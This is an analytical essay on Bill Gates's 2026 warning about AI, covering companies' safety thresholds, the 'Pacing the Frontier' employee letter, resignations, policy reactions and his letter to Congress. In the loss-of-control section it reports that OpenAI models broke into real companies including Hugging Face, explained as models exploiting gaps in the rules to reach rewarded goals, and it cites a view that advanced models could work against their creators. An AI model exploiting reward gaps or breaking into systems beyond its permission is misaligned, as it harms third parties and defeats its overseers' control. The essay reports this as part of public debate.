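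Companies did make promises about some of these. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds. Crossing most of them triggers stronger safeguards first and a halt only if those safeguards fall short, so a company can cross a threshold without breaking its promise.

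**Biological weapons.** Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 both released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models could do this. According to *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026), Gates told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI crossed this threshold early in 2026 and that small groups can now design a new pathogen, which only states could do before. Tech Brew reports that he puts the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, without a calculation to support the figure. The public evidence consists mainly of the companies' own tests and precautions. Gates himself thinks Anthropic's precautions go too far, because people who ask its newest models about cancer get a weaker one.

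**Cyberattacks.** OpenAI's safety policy also covers hacking, for which the 2026 evidence is much stronger. In April Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into real companies, including Modal Labs and Hugging Face.

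The 2023 letter calling for a pause gave **loss of control** as a reason, and OpenAI's policy covers models that can improve themselves. The July break-in is the best evidence that the danger is no longer remote. In a later podcast interview, summarised in Chinese in Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026), Gates explained that such behaviour arises when developers reward a model for reaching a goal and it exploits any gap they left in the rules. The sponsors of three state AI laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But people did regain control. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI shut down the more powerful of the two models involved.

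**Emotional dependence.** OpenAI warned in 2024 that users might come to rely emotionally on ChatGPT's new voice, but treated this as something to study further. No leading developer seems to have promised to stop over it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Rules have been slow to follow. On the day of Gates's essay, Meta settled a lawsuit over children's mental health for $18 billion and accepted a two-hour daily limit on Facebook and Instagram for children, but the settlement did not cover its AI chatbots. The journalist Jake Ward pointed out on CNN that a teenager who reaches the limit could still talk to a chatbot all night.

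**Mass job loss.** The 2023 pause letter asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs", but the companies made no promise to stop there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and offered this as a reason to prepare. By Gates's account, the industry has not crossed this threshold. He told CNN that the change in the job market "has not happened yet", and a month later he told Klein that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed.

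Gates was more careful with Axios, saying the risks in hacking, biology, relationships and control were "flashing either yellow or red". That is easier to defend than his claim to GeekWire that the industry is crossing all five lines. The industry never promised to stop at two of them.

### Did anyone stop?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training briefly. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, several outside experts think the incident may have reached the level that OpenAI's policy calls "critical". OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that level until it has better controls, but it has not said whether the incident qualified.

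Time magazine reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, on the grounds that stopping alone would not help while competitors carried on.

That is very close to what Gates says he hears in private. "Most people you talk to," he told GeekWire, would consider slowing down if everybody else did. But this is weak evidence of how frightened they are. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year if both race ahead and $8 billion if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns $2 billion and the other takes most of its customers. A leader who would slow down if the rival did must think the extra safety is worth at least $2 billion a year. But a leader who values it at $3 billion and one who values it at $300 billion could both keep racing until the rival agrees to slow down, because slowing down alone gives up $8 billion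 a year and leaves the rival's model just as dangerous.

Technology leaders may therefore be worried even though they refuse to stop. But their private remark does not show that they are as alarmed as Gates, because a mildly worried executive could truthfully say the same thing.

### The employees' letter

By the time Gates gave these interviews, many people in the industry had already said this publicly. On July 28, four weeks before his essay, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

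They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause", though they were concerned about the direction of the technology.

The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 by August 2. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

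Most employees did not sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a rough count from the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are a poor measure of how many people were worried, because the statement was only a day old and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, who signed at a much higher rate. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

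The wording also makes the statement poor evidence of what the signatories privately believe. Mowshowitz, who supports it, says it was left vague about the nature of the danger so that people with different views could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called it "softpedaling". Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". The Decoder, a news site, also notes that the signatories disagree with one another. Gates is right that some insiders are more worried than the official wording suggests, but Gao expressed his worry publicly, under his own name.

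The statement also covers much less than Gates's list. It addresses the speed of AI research and the danger of losing control, but not jobs or emotional dependence.

### What leaders have supported in public

Gates told Semafor that he was shocked to be "sort of the first one" to call the situation insane. Tech Brew remarked that Amodei might object, and Gates's claim also conflicts with his own record. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed it.

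They were slower to support limits on their companies. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that the 2023 extinction statement, unlike the pause letter, called for no restrictions. The Center for AI Safety describes a third letter, from October 2025, which had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. This is how the heads of four leading AI companies responded to each appeal:

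| Date | Appeal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause training of the most powerful models for six months | Musk signed |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed |
| October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | None signed |
| July 2026 | Develop the tools for a slowdown | Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed it |
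| September 2026 | Slow down | Amodei made the appeal, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed it |

Amodei made the September appeal a few weeks after Gates's essay. Axios reported the other three leaders' support in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei still opposes a general pause. In November he proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

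This record undermines Gates's claim that leaders hide their fear, at least their fear of catastrophe. Three of the four had warned of extinction three years before he spoke to The New York Times, though they withheld support for slowing down until 2026. His claim fits jobs better, because the industry's leaders disagree openly about them. Amodei expects heavy losses, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects AI to create jobs. If Gates knows Huang, either Huang says something different in private or Gates's "everybody" is an exaggeration.

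### Does candour cost money?

Gates says technology leaders keep quiet about their worries because frank talk puts off investors. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI, and some AI companies are preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

Anthropic's experience suggests that investors don't much mind such warnings. They valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and, after Amodei made his prediction about entry-level jobs, at $380 billion in February 2026. According to The New York Times, however, his warnings put him at odds with the Pentagon, the White House and much of the industry, and Gates complained that people were "attacking the person who's the most open about the downsides".

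Ordinary employees have had more to lose by speaking openly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after journalists exposed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which noted that the companies themselves had acknowledged serious risks. Six of the 13 withheld their names, compared with 267 (24%) of the first 1,134 people to sign the July 2026 statement. People may stay anonymous for many reasons, but speaking openly seems to have become easier, perhaps because the signatories' employers now agreed with the statement.

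### The resignations

A resignation is better evidence of sincere worry than a private remark to Gates, because the person gives up a well-paid job. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July statement, left Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, urged other safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

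Two departures from companies with about 16,000 employees combined are weak evidence of how common such fears are. Neither Coxon nor Robinson ran a company, and both objected mainly to their employers' conduct. In Coxon's view, an executive can be open about the danger and still act irresponsibly.

The same newsletter includes an example that counts against Gates's claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic (looking for weaknesses in its methods of making AI act as intended), publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Anthropic evidently tolerates such frankness from a senior employee.

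### Do the warnings help the companies?

Some critics think AI leaders exaggerate their fears. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A company's warnings about its product can also advertise how powerful the product is.

The suspicion about rules is reasonable. If a compulsory safety review cost $20 million per model, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on one review, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half of its revenue. But some rules would not favour the leaders. For example, a compulsory wait before using a stronger model would first affect the companies that have one. Warnings have also caused the companies trouble. The government took two Anthropic models offline in June, and it also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after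 officials found that it had similar capabilities.

Sacks and Gates both think money distorts what executives say. Sacks's view implies that executives are less worried in private than they sound, while Gates's implies that they are more worried. Public statements alone cannot show who is right, and each could be right about different people. An executive might also stress the risk of extinction to politicians who are writing rules and play down job losses to customers who are about to cut jobs.

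Gates is in a good position to hear what technology leaders say in private. But he named no one in print, and the two versions of his fundraising story sound more like a summary of many conversations than a quotation from one. People may also agree with him because he is famous and has just told them how worried he is.

The Meta case shows what better evidence would look like. Ward, who followed the trial for CNN, said researchers inside the company had long argued for many of the new protections. According to the states, Meta had rejected those protections to earn a little more from advertising. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but the states could take their evidence about the company's internal debates to court. The public has only Gates's account of AI leaders' private fears.

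## How was the essay received, and what has followed?

The best-known replies to Gates were about jobs and taxes, and they said little against his warnings about hacking, biological weapons or children. Other people made statements about AI in the same months without answering Gates:

| When | Who | View | A reply to Gates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26 | Oren Etzioni, computer scientist | Right diagnosis, partly wrong remedies | Yes |
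| By August 28 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Taxes are fine, but not this one | Yes |
| Within a week | Anil Gupta, University of Maryland | No evidence yet of widespread job losses | Yes |
| September | David Sacks, adviser to President Trump | Fear of AI is "becoming a panic" | No |
| Early December | Senator Bernie Sanders | Treat AI as a national emergency | No |
| December 2 | Randi Weingarten, American Federation of Teachers | Pause the riskiest AI development | No |

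Larry Summers and Robert Seamans also appeared in the coverage, but the objections Pringle quoted the day the essay was published dated from 2017, before the current AI boom.

### Huang prefers other taxes

Huang told Fox Business that he was "in favor of taxes" and called them a great way for productive people to contribute to society. Pringle reports that Huang is also "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more. Huang objected to taxing robots and tokens but named no alternative, saying only that there were "probably lots of different ways to approach this".

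A tax on the very rich would cost Huang money without making AI more expensive to use. A token tax could reduce demand for his company's chips. If a customer has a fixed budget of $110 million for AI, a 10% tax leaves $100 million for tokens, so the customer buys about 9% less computing. Huang's preference for taxing the rich therefore suits Nvidia, but it is also consistent with the economic argument against taxing what companies use in production. However, a tax on the rich would not help slow automation, which is Gates's aim, because it would not change the prices an employer faces when choosing between a person and a machine.

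Huang added, "I love the heck out of Bill … but I don't see what he sees." The two men evidently know each other, which casts doubt on Gates's claim that everyone he knows is worried.

### Washington

On the day of the essay, CTV News predicted "significant pushback" from Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, where it said many people blame "doomer" attitudes among technology leaders for AI's bad reputation. Sacks pushed back against such warnings in September, though not in response to Gates. He suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and said it was up to developers to make their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

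Sacks had opposed other plans for the industry before Gates published his essay. In June he called Sanders's proposal for public ownership of shares in AI companies a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Sacks and Gates disagree most directly about safety, since Gates rejects self-regulation.

The White House does not appear to have responded publicly to Gates, and he seems to have few contacts there. When GeekWire asked whether he had taken his proposals to the administration, he replied, "you could tell me who at the White House I should be talking to". He told Axios that neither of the two main parties was "very knowledgeable or being thoughtful about this".

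On August 29, MATR reprinted a New York Times newsletter that used Gates's warning to introduce an interview about a token tax bill in Congress. The essay did not prompt the bill, which was older. Senators Mark Kelly and Ron Wyden published their tax plans after the essay, but that timing alone is weak evidence that Gates influenced them, because other Democrats were already working on similar taxes.

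Coxon's resignation may have had more political effect than the essay. Hallas credits the resignation with starting the new emphasis on AI reform, although Gates had given many of the same warnings a few weeks earlier.

By December, some people wanted to go further than Gates. Fried reports that Weingarten, whose union supports the token tax bill, demanded an immediate pause in developing and deploying advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks. In August, Gates had said only that he would probably support a credible plan for a global slowdown.

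At least one AI safety researcher influenced Gates before he published the essay. He told GeekWire about an August 11 podcast with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt said that as AI systems become more capable, their developers understand less of what happens inside them, and that very advanced models could end up working against their creators. Gates asked, "What kind of risk have we chosen to run here?"

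### One future among several

Several commentators were as interested in the author as in the argument. Two days after publication, the speaker on the law firm Paul Weiss's podcast thought the essay was notable mainly for who had written it. Alexander, who writes about AI and universities, thought it might show what some very rich and powerful people are thinking. The Verge's *Bill Gates is deeply worried about AI* described Gates as "seeking to reclaim a central role" in shaping the technology. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* compared the essay favourably with manifestos by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, because it did not read like a sales pitch.

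Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence* engages more closely with the argument. It calls the essay one of the more responsible statements by a technology leader, but objects that Gates treats one possible future as certain. His forecast assumes that AI will keep improving quickly, become reliable, outperform people at many kinds of mental work, spread to physical work through robots, and reach companies faster than earlier technologies did. It also assumes that competition will prevent a slowdown.

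If each of those six assumptions had an 80% chance of being right and they were independent, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. The true figure would be higher because they are not independent: companies will adopt a model quickly if it is reliable. Gates's argument also doesn't depend on all six, since office workers could lose their jobs even if robots fell short of his expectations.

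Serious Insights then tests his proposals in four different futures:

| Future | What happens to AI | Problem for Gates's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Global Platform Leaders | A few companies control the best models | Those companies and their governments could capture a global institution |
| Fragmented Intelligence | Countries and regions build incompatible systems | A token tax could send work abroad, and reserved jobs could become trade barriers |
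| Energy-Limited Intelligence | Electricity and chips stay scarce | A token tax makes a scarce resource dearer still |
| Augmented Commons | Open models run on local computers | A token tax is hard to collect |

Gates could reply that governments don't have to be certain before they prepare. If preparing for mass job losses costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm, it is worth doing if the chance of those losses is above 10%. This reply works best for measures that would be useful in several futures, such as tracking job losses or reporting AI accidents. It is less convincing for a token tax, which depends on companies continuing to sell AI by the token.

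Serious Insights also raises a problem with Human Reserved that Gates does not discuss. People become experts by doing junior work. If AI takes over that work, a country could reserve its senior jobs for humans and eventually have nobody qualified to do them. Employers are already hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, so a government that reserved skilled work might have to protect training posts as well.

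### Does it matter that Gates is the one saying it?

Gates published the essay while returning to public life after a scandal. Early in 2026, the release of emails from Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender, drew new attention to Gates's dealings with him. Gates withdrew from an AI conference in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. On June 10 he answered questions from the House Oversight Committee for nearly six hours. GeekWire describes the interview as voluntary and notes that Gates is not accused of wrongdoing.

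Gates told the committee that his association with Epstein was "a grave error in judgment", CTV News reports. He acknowledged to Axios that what he called a "huge mistake" could affect how much weight his voice carries on AI, according to Tech Brew. He compared the situation with Microsoft's antitrust trial and his divorce, when he had been less able to speak out.

A second reason to question Gates is the antitrust case, in which a federal judge found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly under his leadership. Gates told The New York Times that this history and his great wealth might make him a flawed messenger. But he argued that he was unusually well placed to speak because he understands the technology and the industry and no longer has a company's profits to protect, and he thought a warning from an "innovation lover" might be "even more poignant".

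Gates says in the essay that he has diversified his investments considerably but still has financial ties to technology, and that any profits will go to the Gates Foundation. He leaves readers to decide whether this clouds his view. The disclosure appears in *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali* (2026), a full Italian translation of the essay.

Gates's investments give him a reason to oppose the taxes and regulation he argues for. A token tax or a delay in releasing new models would tend to reduce AI companies' profits and the value of his shares. The foundation's partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are a subtler concern, because they give him a reason to emphasise what AI can do for poor countries and to avoid offending those companies. He avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name in the New York Times interview.

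None of this affects most of his economic case, because payroll records and tax rates are the same whoever cites them. His credibility matters much more for his claim that AI leaders are frightened in private, since the public has to take his word for it. It also matters for his plans to persuade politicians, who may not want to appear with him.

### What the public thinks

A Pew survey published the week before the essay suggests that Gates was addressing people who already shared his worry. In it, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 5% expected it to increase the number, and 24% expected little difference or weren't sure. Pringle reports that young people were about as worried as their elders, with 73% expecting fewer career opportunities.

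The 64% figure came from an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults. Pew's surveys of this kind usually include several thousand people, so chance is unlikely to explain a seven-percentage-point rise. Pew also surveyed AI experts in 2024, and only 39% of them expected fewer jobs.

People can expect job losses without wanting Gates's remedies. Pew came closer to asking about "Human Reserved" jobs in May 2017, when it asked 4,135 adults to imagine that robots and computers could do many of today's jobs. In that scenario, 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper, and 85% favoured restricting machines to work that is dangerous or unhealthy for people.

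Those answers suggest that the basic idea behind Human Reserved is popular, but they are old and give little indication of how much people would pay for it. Survey respondents could agree with a limit without paying anything, and a family that had to pay an extra $10,920 a year for human care might answer differently.

### From the essay to the letter

Gates promised in the essay to share more ideas in the following months and to write more about each of the three main risks. He also said the Gates Foundation's Goalkeepers report in September would describe the foundation's work with AI. According to GeekWire, part of that work is getting AI models to handle African languages as well as English.

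His main follow-up on policy was the open letter to Congress on December 4, which he called a bipartisan agenda for the first 100 days. Fried describes it as a rare call from Gates for specific domestic laws. It turns several of the essay's general worries into requests:

| Subject | Essay, August | Letter, December |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Tax AI tokens and robots | Change tax law to favour employing people |
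| Reserved jobs | Teaching would be a mix, with a person in charge | Consider reserving some jobs, including teaching |
| Job losses | Retraining and a stronger safety net | Federal money to track losses, retrain workers and run large support programmes |
| Children | Warns about AI companions | National standards, age checks and a ban on designs meant to replace human relationships |
| Government's own use of AI | Simplify applications for public services | Fund trials in public services and use AI in Congress |

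The tax request is much broader than the one in August. Congress could favour employment by taxing tokens, cutting payroll tax or making write-offs for machines less generous. The last two might appeal to critics who accept that the tax system favours machines but dislike a special tax on AI. They would also let Congress claim to have followed Gates's advice without adopting his best-known proposal.

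On jobs, Gates argues that "only the federal government has the capacity to respond at the necessary scale", according to Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*. He points to the millions of people Washington put to work during the Depression, the veterans it educated after the Second World War and the trillions it spent during the COVID pandemic. In each case Congress was responding to an obvious crisis or war. Gates concedes that AI's effect on jobs is still relatively small, but says lawmakers will be too late if they wait until it is much larger.

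He has also become more confident about the technology. In August he wrote, in both the essay and its abridged reprint, that AI would soon be substantially better than people at "many tasks". In his letter, he changed this to "most tasks". The day before he published the letter, he told an Axios audience that he expected significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years.

His view of the AI companies' role has shifted too. In August he welcomed their proposals but did not want them to lead the response. In the letter he says he agrees with recent essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which call for restrictions and safety standards. He still wants Congress to make the rules, but he now supports rules that the industry's leaders have suggested. That agreement may help the rules pass, but it also exposes him to Sacks's charge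 that large AI companies want regulation that suits them.

The Human Reserved proposal has made less progress. In the letter, Gates asks lawmakers to identify "areas of work that should not be automated", but he still doesn't say who should choose them or by what criteria. Fried's report on the letter mentions no government, party or bill that has taken up the idea. The publicly funded jobs in the Casar bill are similar, but the bill would not stop a company from automating existing jobs.
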